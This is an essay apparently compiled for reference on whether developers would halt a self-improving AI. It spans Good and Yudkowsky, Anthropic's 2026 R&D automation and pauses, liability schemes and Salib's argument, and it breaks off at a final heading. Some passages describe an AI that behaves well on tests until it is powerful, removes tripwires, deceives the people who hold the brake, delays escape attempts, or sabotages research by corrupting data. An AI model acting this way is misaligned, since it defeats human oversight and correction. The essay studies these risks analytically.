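# Would developers halt a self-improving AI they do not fully understand?

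## What self-improving AI is and what it means to halt it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build even better ones. In full RSI, humans take no part. Writers on the risks of AI have worried about this process for decades, because a system that improved itself quickly could become something its makers no longer understood before they had made sure its goals were safe. An old claim in the field is that developers would rarely halt such a system unless they had already solved the problem of safe goals. Some writers expected self-interest to restrain developers, while others thought competition would keep them going even when they saw the danger. For most of its history, this debate was about hypothetical systems. By 2026, AI companies were reporting that their own models did much of the work of building the next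 ones, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had begun to delay parts of that work deliberately.

### From Good's machine to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good had the core of the idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

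In his better-known version, Good (1966, though most later writers date the paper to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later accounts have tended to omit.

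Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed a less capable starting point, which he called a seed AI. This is a first AI that its programmers build to improve its own design. It can be well below human level at most things, as long as it can read its own code, find a better way to do some part of its thinking, install the change and repeat the process with the improved version. This all happens inside one program, with no staff or factory to slow it down. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* over how far this could go. Yudkowsky thought a single system might race ahead of the rest of the world, while Robin Hanson, an economist, expected advances to come from many groups that trade with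 and copy one another.

Good's proof and the seed AI picture both leave open how fast this would happen. The process accelerates if each gain in design skill lets the machine find a larger gain than the last, and no more slowly, but it can level off if each gain is smaller than the one before, however clever the first machine was. Yudkowsky later recast the intelligence explosion as a question about how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. Sceptics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect those gains to diminish.

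### The loop as it runs today

Current models do not rewrite themselves as a seed AI would. A model such as Claude consists mostly of weights, a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and contains no readable program for it to revise. A company that wants a better model trains another one, so each round of improvement depends on the company's staff, computers and schedule.

In rough outline, a cycle of self-improvement starts when a training run ends and the company's staff can use the new model, before customers do. They run it as agents, copies that work on a task for hours, execute code and hand parts of the job to other agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's count for August 2026 of about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The agents write and repair the software that trains models and run experiments on how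 to train them better. Researchers choose most of the questions, decide which answers to believe and put the useful ones into the plan for the next training run. That run starts with pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage, followed by stages that shape how the model behaves. It produces a new model, and staff start the next cycle with a better assistant.

AI models can already do some of the research work well. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these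 results as a speed-up of real training, since they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

In a harder trial, a team of agents worked on an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

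Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen of them described much the same progression, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles sub-tasks alone while people still set the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. Anthropic's examples fall somewhere in the middle of this progression.

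### How far the loop is automated

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers only lines merged into the production codebase; with scripts and throwaway experiments included, the company's leaders have estimated 90% or more. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share of merged lines, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. But it surely overstates Claude's share of the work of building the next model, which also involves decisions that a count of lines doesn't measure. Anthropic also concedes that the eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

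On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of AI involvement in its research and development (R&D) as a whole. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 a general instruction is enough for the AI to do most of the work itself, under a person's supervision. Anthropic labels this level "leads", which in ordinary speech would suggest more independence than the definition does. Mint reports that Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI at least collaborated in more than 90%. So about two thirds of the work was still done under close direction. None of it had reached AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide how to address it, and build, test and deploy a solution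 alone.

The August figure of 26% seems to be the latest. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, who still cited it on 3 December 2026, along with an intermediate figure of 3% for March. He also dated the 80% share of code to the end of 2025, some months earlier than Anthropic's own essay does.

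The work still left to people is mostly deciding what to do next, and the evidence on whether models can do this well is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. Selecting only poor human choices favoured the model, however. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

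These figures all come from Anthropic itself, and AI did some of the assessment. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that AI developers share no standard method for such measurements and that having AI assess AI-made work is risky. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence more generally as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

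The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that humans remained in control of it, though Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

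### Friendliness and alignment

Yudkowsky turned Good's wish for machines with "the aim of serving human beings" into the problem of Friendliness. A Friendly AI has goals that are good for people and keeps them as it changes itself. Solving Friendliness means knowing how to guarantee both. Keeping the goals may be as hard as choosing them. A seed AI that edits its own code could edit its goals too, or copy them with a small error, and such errors could accumulate over thousands of revisions. Good behaviour in the first version would then be poor evidence that the thousandth version would behave well.

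AI companies today speak instead of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is a weaker notion, because a model could be perfectly aligned with a developer whose intentions are bad for everyone else. Alignment also comes in degrees. A company can test a model and truthfully report that it is better aligned than the last one, without being able to guarantee anything about the models that model will help build.

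The two ideas differ most when models help make their successors. Today, developers replace one model with another, so no program is editing its own goals. But Anthropic raises a worry very close to the old one, that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A developer who reports good alignment results has therefore not met the old claim's condition, which was Friendliness.

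### What a developer can halt

A halt is any deliberate stop by a developer; slowing down without stopping is pacing. The self-improvement loop runs through a company rather than a single program, so a developer can stop it, or appear to, at several points. A stop at any of these points can be called a "pause", which causes confusion because a company can truthfully announce a pause while AI continues to improve AI.

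Holding back a release is the narrowest halt. Customers do not get the model, but the company's researchers can still use it, and the self-improvement loop needs no other users. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased, and that three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 had expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. Secrecy was one reason. Another was that computers serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so a company that withholds a model may free up capacity for its own research.

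Stopping internal use goes further, because the newest model then contributes nothing to the next one. However, staff can still use the previous model, and any training run already under way continues. A developer can also limit internal use without stopping it entirely. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic delayed the "full" internal deployment of one frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability so far), which may have allowed some use in the meantime.

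A developer can also stop a training run or postpone one. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Existing models stay in use in the meantime, and some of what they find could improve the delayed run. How much they find depends on what else the company changes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, which presumably took some effort away from making models more capable. A developer can still release models during such a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released two models on 9 November, when the delay was already in force.

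The halt that most directly affects self-improvement is a ban on using a new model in AI research. Staff may use the model for other work, and the company may sell it, but nobody may use it to make future models more capable. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced on 30 November 2026, is a brief halt of this sort. It applies to each new frontier model, so researchers can keep using older ones, and it exempts work on safety and security.

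The widest halt would cover the whole programme: no new training, no AI-assisted work on more capable models and no new releases. A company that did this would stop its own loop but not those at other companies. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that a single developer could do this immediately, but that it would mainly change which developer was in the lead.

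## The claim that only designers who had solved Friendliness would hold it back

The claim that designers would rarely hold back a self-improving AI unless they had already solved Friendliness is a reconstruction from several things Yudkowsky wrote, most of them in late 2008. No single text seems to state it outright, and his writings don't all support the same version of it.

The claim relies on an older distinction, which Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) draws between how to create a mind at or above human level and whether that mind will be benevolent. If good goals came along with intelligence, designers would have nothing to solve before letting the AI run. The closest thing to the claim is in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post of 3 December 2008 from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. The post lists the courses he thought AI development could take.

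### Three trajectories and one brake

Yudkowsky worried most about a scenario in which programmers who understand little about intelligence create a mind that is less intelligent than they are but runs much faster. It improves itself until it is as intelligent as a very smart human. It then figures out for itself how intelligence works and rapidly becomes superintelligent.

Yudkowsky also allowed for a mind that performs many tasks well but can't usefully modify itself. Researchers who partly understand it improve it, and it progresses fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He found this less likely but couldn't rule it out. The loop at today's AI companies looks more like this than like the nightmare scenario.

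The remaining trajectory is the only one in which something could hold the AI back. In it, the programmers understand intelligence well enough to build a mind that changes itself precisely and can prove that each change is correct, or at least not catastrophic. Yudkowsky saw no other way to hit a target as narrow as a Friendly AI. The programmers' insight would speed such a mind up, but the demand for proof would slow it down, and a notion like "your goal system isn't verified enough" could temporarily hold back a particular improvement.

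This only weakly supports the claim. The brake works on single steps, so it is closer to pacing the AI than to halting it. Yudkowsky also did not write that designers on the other two courses would refuse to stop, but he mentioned nothing that would make them stop. The missing argument could be about what those designers want, know or can do, or it could be that they would run out of time, which Yudkowsky emphasized.

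### How much time there would be

Yudkowsky used a number from nuclear physics to explain why self-improvement might be sudden. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For a self-improving AI, *k* is roughly the number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

Most self-improving programs so far have had a low *k*. Yudkowsky's simplest example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and can do the same to itself. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find more savings. The next round brings the total gain to 24% and the one after that to 24.8%, but the total never passes 25%. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, went further. It used rules of thumb, including rules for inventing new rules, and could revise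 those too. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before, and then it ran out of useful changes to make.

Yudkowsky concluded that a system that feeds its gains back into itself should either "flatline or FOOM", FOOM being his word for an explosive rise. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. If he was right, designers would hardly ever face a real decision about halting, because the system would either stall on its own or improve too fast for them to stop it.

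Yudkowsky used the reactor comparison to illustrate that lack of time. He wrote that in an accident with a sphere of plutonium, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even at *k* = 1.0006, which is fast enough to kill people before they can take a breath. Computers also run much faster than human thought, so people couldn't count on a warning.

But the first man-made chain reaction had the same *k* and was quite leisurely. As Yudkowsky himself had recounted in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* nine days earlier, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite doubled its output every two minutes in December 1942, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes. The formula in Craig's lecture notes *Criticality and time constants* (2006) accounts for the difference. The number of neutrons after a time *t* is

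N(t) = N₀ e^((k − 1)t/τ)

where τ is the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next. The doubling time is therefore τ ln 2/(*k* − 1), or about 1,155 times τ when *k* is 1.0006. If τ is a thousandth of a second, output doubles in a little over a second. Yudkowsky's tenth of a second needs a τ of less than a ten-thousandth. Fermi's two minutes imply an average of about a tenth of a second, because a small share of the neutrons in a pile come out seconds late, and ordinary reactors depend on these stragglers to stay controllable. In the plutonium accident the reaction grows without them. So *k* determines whether the reaction grows at all, and τ determines whether anyone can do something about it.

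For a self-improving AI, τ corresponds to the time from one improvement to the next. That time could be very short for a seed AI that edits its own code. A company that has to train a new model for each round may need months, so even if every round led to twice as much further progress as the last (*k* = 2), its staff would have months between doublings to notice. The real cycle is somewhat shorter, because agents also make improvements between training runs. Still, the comparison depends on an assumption about speed, which *k* alone doesn't determine.

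Yudkowsky noted that the analogy was inexact. A program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over, so its growth would be less regular than a uranium heap's. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, his list of positions of 11 December 2008, he also allowed for a FOOM that takes two years and maintained that his core argument would still hold. When Hanson remarked that an AI visible after one year would leave the world a year to destroy it, the answer was that a project might well stay secret for two years. Even if it did, its designers would know about it, and lack of time would no longer explain why they wouldn't stop.

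### What designers want

Developers who had not solved Friendliness might not want to hold a self-improving AI back. People who build an AI to improve itself, and who have no particular theory of what could go wrong with its goals, will take improvement as a sign that the project is working. When Eurisko stalled, Lenat pruned its rules to help it continue, as one would expect of any engineer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* saw "little demand for elaborate braking systems" as long as AI was advancing at a manageable pace. He added that the people who most want to slow down probably have the least influence over the rate of progress.

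This plausibly describes a mood, but Yudkowsky didn't rest his case on it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he wrote that good intentions are common and easy to have. Designers with good intentions and no theory of Friendliness can have plenty of reasons to stop, such as fear for their own lives or an order from a court or ministry.

The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for such reasons in 2010, when he set out Good's argument step by step. An explosion requires each machine to design a better one, not just be capable of it, and motives could prevent this at several points. People might not want to build such systems. Governments might prevent it, though Chalmers thought it unclear whether they could do so indefinitely. The machines might also be unwilling, either because people had designed them that way or because they could see that more capable successors were not in their interest. Chalmers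 granted that a single AI with a strong wish for better successors would be enough to start an explosion if it came first, but thought that if other AIs already existed, they might keep it in check.

Nobody needs to have solved Friendliness to act on any of these motives. A government can ban something on suspicion alone, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in 2026 without claiming to have solved Friendliness. The claim includes the word "rarely", so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. But it seems weak as an argument about motives unless competition drives designers to continue, and in that case their lack of insight isn't the reason they continue.

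### What designers know

The better argument is that designers without a theory of Friendliness have no standard for judging that the AI should stop. In what Yudkowsky called the default case, researchers with "shallow insights" build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes are improvements on the whole, but some may shift its values slightly. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, and whatever values it has by then become permanent.

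A designer who wanted to intervene would have to do so before that point, in response to a drift that might not be visible. Capability scores would be rising. The AI might also do well on tests of its behaviour, since an AI with bad goals has reason to behave until it is powerful enough that attempts to shut it down no longer matter. Yudkowsky thought testing could never guarantee that the programmers had given the AI the values they intended. He thought careful researchers were distinguished by their ability to tell a strong assurance from a weak one and their understanding that a single misstep could be fatal.

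Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* illustrates what such researchers would see with a hypothetical self-improving AI whose makers are still loading and testing its motivations. They can call its goal system unfinished because they have some idea of what a finished one would be. A designer without that idea might see only that the same AI had passed every test so far.

Yudkowsky also made a quantitative argument in a comment on Fox and Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013). If every self-modification carries an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that they are still intact after *n* modifications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a billion modifications, that chance is about 37% if *p* is one in a billion, and practically zero if *p* is one in a million. A designer might give a safety scheme a 40% chance of working and decide to take the gamble when failure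 is close to certain. Yudkowsky argued that the only solution is a method that removes the independent risk at each step, and that people who are content with 40% never examine their scheme closely enough to find out that they need one.

Much of this depends on the number of steps. If each generation of models has a 1% risk of altering the goals, they survive twenty generations intact about 82% of the time. Those are poor odds if the stakes are what Yudkowsky thought they were, but disaster is far from certain, and people can examine each generation before it helps to train the next. But a training run changes far more than one edit to a program does, so the risk per step could be well above 1%. Nobody can reliably estimate it, which rather supports Yudkowsky's point about not knowing.

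Designers who can't tell a sound goal system from a drifting one lack an important reason to stop, but they may still have others.

### What designers are able to do

Designers who know they should stop the AI, and want to, might also fail because it gets in their way. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would tend to develop the same few drives. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess, for example, will win more games if it is more intelligent and has more computing power, and none if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. So it has reason to improve itself, acquire resources, and protect its existence and its goals, even though its programmers specified none of this. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argue that an AI that is better than people at designing AI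 may improve itself to achieve its other goals, and that each improvement then makes it better at improving itself.

Omohundro described tendencies, which designers might be able to counteract, and he had in mind systems that pursue their goals consistently. Whether self-improvement would be one of these tendencies is unsettled, and Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it would not.

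Another version of the argument is that some AIs couldn't function without self-modification. In many proposed designs for general AI, the program revises its own ways of thinking as a normal part of thinking, so a designer who disabled self-modification for safety's sake would disable the AI. This shows that a designer might be unable to remove the self-improvement and keep the AI, but not that the designer couldn't turn the AI off. The argument also doesn't apply very well to current models, which run with fixed weights.

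Friendliness becomes relevant when the brake is part of the AI. Suppose designers install a tripwire, code that suspends the AI at the first sign that it is looking for ways to deceive them. A self-improving AI could later remove the tripwire. It would leave the tripwire in place only if, by its own goals, being suspended and examined in those circumstances was better than carrying on. Yudkowsky, replying to a commenter in the 2013 discussion, called building such goals a hard open problem. If he was right, designers can rely on an internal brake only once they have solved a good part of Friendliness. This is probably the strongest link between Friendliness and the *ability* to halt. Yudkowsky still wanted tripwires, but as a fallback that would reveal that a whole approach had failed. He thought it suicidal to correct the problem that had set off the tripwire and then declare the AI back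 on track.

An external brake, such as control over the AI's computers, doesn't require the AI's cooperation. A capable enough AI might persuade or deceive the people in charge of the brake, but designers can act before it becomes that capable.

### Stopping without understanding

The obvious objection to this claim is that people often switch off things they don't understand. During Fermi's experiment, an emergency control rod dropped at 11:30 in the morning, while the pile was still short of critical, because an ionization chamber had registered too much radiation. Fermi then told everyone to go to lunch. The device that dropped the rod used only a radiation threshold, with no theory of fission, and it erred on the safe side.

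The reply is that somebody had to choose what to measure. Radiation was a good choice because it could kill the people in the room. Nobody has a comparable instrument for drift in an AI's goals. A developer could set the threshold on capability instead, which is easier to test for and requires no theory of Friendliness. That would work for stopping, but deciding whether to start again would be harder. Fermi could resume after lunch because he had a theory of how the pile would behave. That morning, with the last control rod about halfway out, he had pointed to the spot on the graph where the radiation would level off, and it rose no higher. A developer without such a theory needs some other reason to resume, such as the end of a set period, as with Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

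A related objection is that ignorance can itself be the reason to stop. A designer who realizes they have no idea what the system will do next needs no proof about goal systems to halt it. This seems right, and it is the most damaging objection to the claim as worded. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that designers seldom see their own ignorance so clearly. Most of the people he argued with had a safety idea that they thought might well work. Also, someone who regards ignorance as a reason to stop would probably have stopped before building a self-improving AI, so the people who have one to halt will mostly be those whom ignorance didn't deter. But neither answer covers a developer who becomes worried after seeing what the system does.

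One can also object that designers who have solved Friendliness have the least need to hold their AI back, since they can guarantee its goals. The third trajectory helps answer this, because Yudkowsky's guarantee is a procedure that the AI has to go through at every change, over perhaps a billion changes, and at any given moment the proof for some improvement may not be ready. Designers with a solution would therefore hold the AI back often but briefly, and would rarely need a long halt. The people most likely to call a long halt are those who understand the problem well enough to see that they haven't solved it, which is close to how Yudkowsky described his careful researchers. The claim would be easier to defend if it were about designers who had understood the problem of Friendliness rather than solved it.

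Even then, the people who understood the problem might not be the ones who had an AI to halt. Fox and Sotala addressed their 2013 critique to the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then called, which hoped to perfect a theory of Friendliness and then build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. They doubted that it could win that race. Existing projects such as OpenCog were big, messy systems that combined whatever techniques seemed to work, and teams building that way would be faster than one that had to prove everything. Fox and Sotala therefore wanted safety measures for such systems, even if the measures were imperfect. If the pure approach had a 10% chance of complete safety, they would prefer one with a 40% chance of a 40% promise of safety, which multiplies out to 16%.

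Yudkowsky replied that you don't know what you don't know. He had seen many schemes that their inventors gave a 40% chance of success and that he was sure had none. If the true chance is near zero, the 16% falls to near zero too. Other commenters disagreed about whether several weak safeguards could add up to a strong one. Three safeguards that each fail half the time will all fail one time in eight if their failures are independent. But if a superhuman AI can find one trick that defeats all three, they are worth no more than a single safeguard.

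Fox and Sotala conceded that the all-or-nothing approach would be right, however poor its chances, if an intelligence explosion was certain to follow soon after the first general AI, but they didn't think anyone knew this. If there was more time, they wanted the Institute to share its insights with the teams building the messy systems, since one of those teams would probably be the first to have an AI to switch off.

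## The view that self-interest would restrain developers, or the AI itself

Self-interest might lead developers, or the AI itself, to halt self-improvement even if no one has a theory of Friendliness. Hanson argued in 2008 that developers would slow down if they had to pay for the harm their AI caused. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has since argued that a self-improving AI would hold itself back because a more capable successor would threaten it much as AI threatens people.

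### How liability changes the decision

In *Wrapping Up* (2008), a post from his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson thought that strangers cooperate mostly because conflict destroys the resources they both want and because institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. He thought your neighbours should let you raise a pit bull only if you can pay for the injuries it causes, and that AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps by carrying insurance, that they could pay for the harm their creations might plausibly do. If developers or their insurers feared such harm, he expected them to test for it and slow development "as needed".

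Suppose a company could test a new AI for six months before letting it work on its own successor, but the delay would cost $200 million. Without the tests, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people, and the tests would halve that chance. A company that never has to pay for the damage loses $200 million by testing and gains nothing. If it has to pay in full, it should expect to pay $500 million on average without the tests and $250 million with them, so testing leaves it $50 million better off. By the same calculation, an insurer would have to charge at least $500 million to cover the untested AI. It could offer a large discount for testing, and would want to check that the company had done the tests.

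The kind of liability matters too. In a later post, *Foom Liability*, Hanson noted that courts judge familiar accidents, such as car crashes, by a standard of negligence, under which people pay only if they weren't careful enough. Owners of dynamite or pet tigers face strict liability, which makes them pay for the damage however careful they were, because it is harder to say how much care is enough. Hanson wanted strict liability for self-improving AI for the same reason. This partly answers the old claim about designers who don't understand their AI. Their ignorance may protect them under a negligence rule, since nobody can say what a careful developer would have done, but under strict liability they would still have to pay.

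But someone still has to estimate the 1% chance of an accident. Hanson took Yudkowsky to fear that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger. If everyone in the example thought the chance was one in 100,000, the expected bill would be $500,000, and nobody would accept a delay costing $200 million to reduce it. Insurers normally correct such mistakes by learning from small claims. They would have none to learn from if an AI could grow within weeks from too weak to notice to too strong to stop, as Yudkowsky thought possible.

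Hanson replied that Yudkowsky felt urgency because most AI researchers disagreed with him. If they agreed, Hanson argued, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. That may be true, but it implies that liability restrains only people who already believe there is something to fear.

### Growth across many firms

Another reason Hanson thought insurers and courts would have time to react was that he didn't expect one project's AI to get far ahead of the others. He distinguished an AI's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many smaller parts and knowledge it accumulates). If progress comes mostly from content, and developers follow common standards that let them share it, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. Developers who still worried about losing the race could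 exchange shares in one another's companies.

A lone project would need a long run of architectural insights for its AI to take over the world. Hanson imagined twenty, each doubling the system's effectiveness and helping the project find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times more effective, which he considered nowhere near enough. He also saw little sign of such insights in AI research, where people mostly rearranged a few old ideas. Historical trends suggested to him that the world economy might, sometime in the next century, move within several years to a growth rate a hundred or a thousand times higher, but he doubted that a single project could grow that fast.

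Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could share much knowledge. Two AIs that learned about apples separately would store that knowledge in different forms, so a developer would usually find it easier to train a new system than to import another's knowledge. He also thought Hanson had left out the harder question. Even if no AI gets ahead of the others, all of them together could get ahead of people, and AIs that placed no value on human life would gain by agreeing to cut slow, unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on the same institutions as people to keep peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate people without wrecking those institutions.

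The self-improvement loop in 2026 involves large staffs, agents running in shared data centres and months of training, so it is closer to the gradual industry Hanson described than to an AI that nobody notices until it is too late. However, companies that keep their newest models for internal use share less than he hoped. If growth is spread over many firms, one firm's decision to continue is less likely to be fatal, but halting also achieves less.

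### Damage too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example could pay only $10 billion, including insurance, its expected bill would fall to $100 million without the tests and $50 million with them. Testing would save it $50 million but cost $200 million, so it would skip the tests even though it had estimated the danger correctly.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, gave the example of an AI that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so most of the harm would go uncompensated. An article in Noema adds that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. If the AI kills everyone, nobody is left to sue, and the company pays nothing.

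Weil's remedy is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. They would make the company pay for the large risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing an accident that leads to a lawsuit, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and for which nobody could ever collect damages. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, so a court would have to add $10 billion to the award in the smaller case to make the company take the catastrophe into account. The court would also need a way to estimate the 0.1%.

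Hanson avoids asking a court for that estimate by using a formula:

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

D is what the company owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount that makes even a nearly harmless incident expensive, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, a large change in the AI's values and an attempt to escape its owner's control. If M and H are both $10 million and F is 2, the company owes $160 million when three signs are present and $5.12 billion when all eight are. Legislators would still have to choose M and F, and would probably argue about the danger as they did.

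Hanson's proposal relies on near misses. A disaster of the kind Yudkowsky described requires many things to go wrong at once, so Hanson expected many more cases in which an AI tried to hide its plans and failed, or escaped but could do little damage. Developers trying to avoid paying for those cases would also be guarding against the worst one. In a discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a commenter suggested that failed attempts are to be expected, because the first AI to try to break free will probably be one that has badly overestimated its chances. The reply was that an AI with any sense of strategy will wait if it expects to be caught, and that the better developers are at preventing early attempts, the more capable the AI will be when one finally succeeds. Yudkowsky nevertheless said he could see Hanson's scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

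American law falls well short of Hanson's proposal. According to LawAI, plaintiffs generally have to show something like malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In February 2025, *Insuring emerging risks* was still recommending strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and broader punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. The report predicted that insurers would find new business in covering AI agents and cyberattacks, which suggests that insurance will cover ordinary losses sooner than the ones Yudkowsky worried about. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, would require the most ambitious AI companies to carry roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. Its author at first thought such liability would be almost a ban on advanced AI, but came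 to prefer it to a ban or a pause. In the example above, $50 billion of cover would make the tests worthwhile again.

### Why an AI might not want a successor

Salib's paper, published with Lawfare in May 2024, begins with the usual case for fearing advanced AI, which rests on drives like those Omohundro described and on the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Neither depends on who builds the AI, so an AI considering a more capable successor has the same grounds for concern. Salib treats words such as "fear" as metaphors, since the AI only has to act as if it had these reasons.

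An AI could not simply copy its goal into its successor. Salib considers an AI that earns a reward for each paper clip it makes. If the copy earns a reward only for its own paper clips, the two are rivals for the same metal. Giving them a shared reward fails too, because an AI often learns to value something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Researchers once rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. A paper clip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal, while its successor finds that casting is more efficient and learns to value that. The successor would make more paper clips but would be a failure by the original's standards. The original couldn't easily copy its attachment to bending either, because that attachment is stored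 among billions of numbers it can't interpret.

Salib next claims that an AI able to improve itself would probably recognise this danger. He distinguishes between improving itself, recognising the risk and aligning a successor. The outcome depends mostly on whether the AI can recognise the risk before it can align a successor. If it can, it pauses, though it may already have improved itself for a while. Otherwise it never has a reason to pause. Salib expects recognition to come first because it seems the easiest of the three abilities. Most people can follow *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and none has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say in it, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

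He adds that AIs would be likely to solve alignment before they could improve themselves only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably be close to solving alignment too. This makes the dangerous sequence less alarming, but it assumes that problems are about as hard for people as they are for AIs.

Finally, Salib claims that AIs could cooperate to resist improvement. Without cooperation, a race might force each of them to improve against its own interests. They might be able to coordinate by showing one another their code or predicting what an exact copy would do, and at first only a few AIs would need to agree. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used formal models to question whether an AI would want to improve itself. Salib notes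 that Gans assumed the AI could do so only by creating specialised power-seeking systems and that it couldn't solve alignment.

So far, models that can describe the danger have kept working on their successors. Salib found that GPT-4 could readily explain it, and Claude now does much of Anthropic's research. This isn't a clean test of Salib's argument, which is about AIs with settled goals that could improve themselves whatever their developers wanted. But it shows that developers can get substantial self-improvement from systems that may not want it.

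### Improvements an AI might accept

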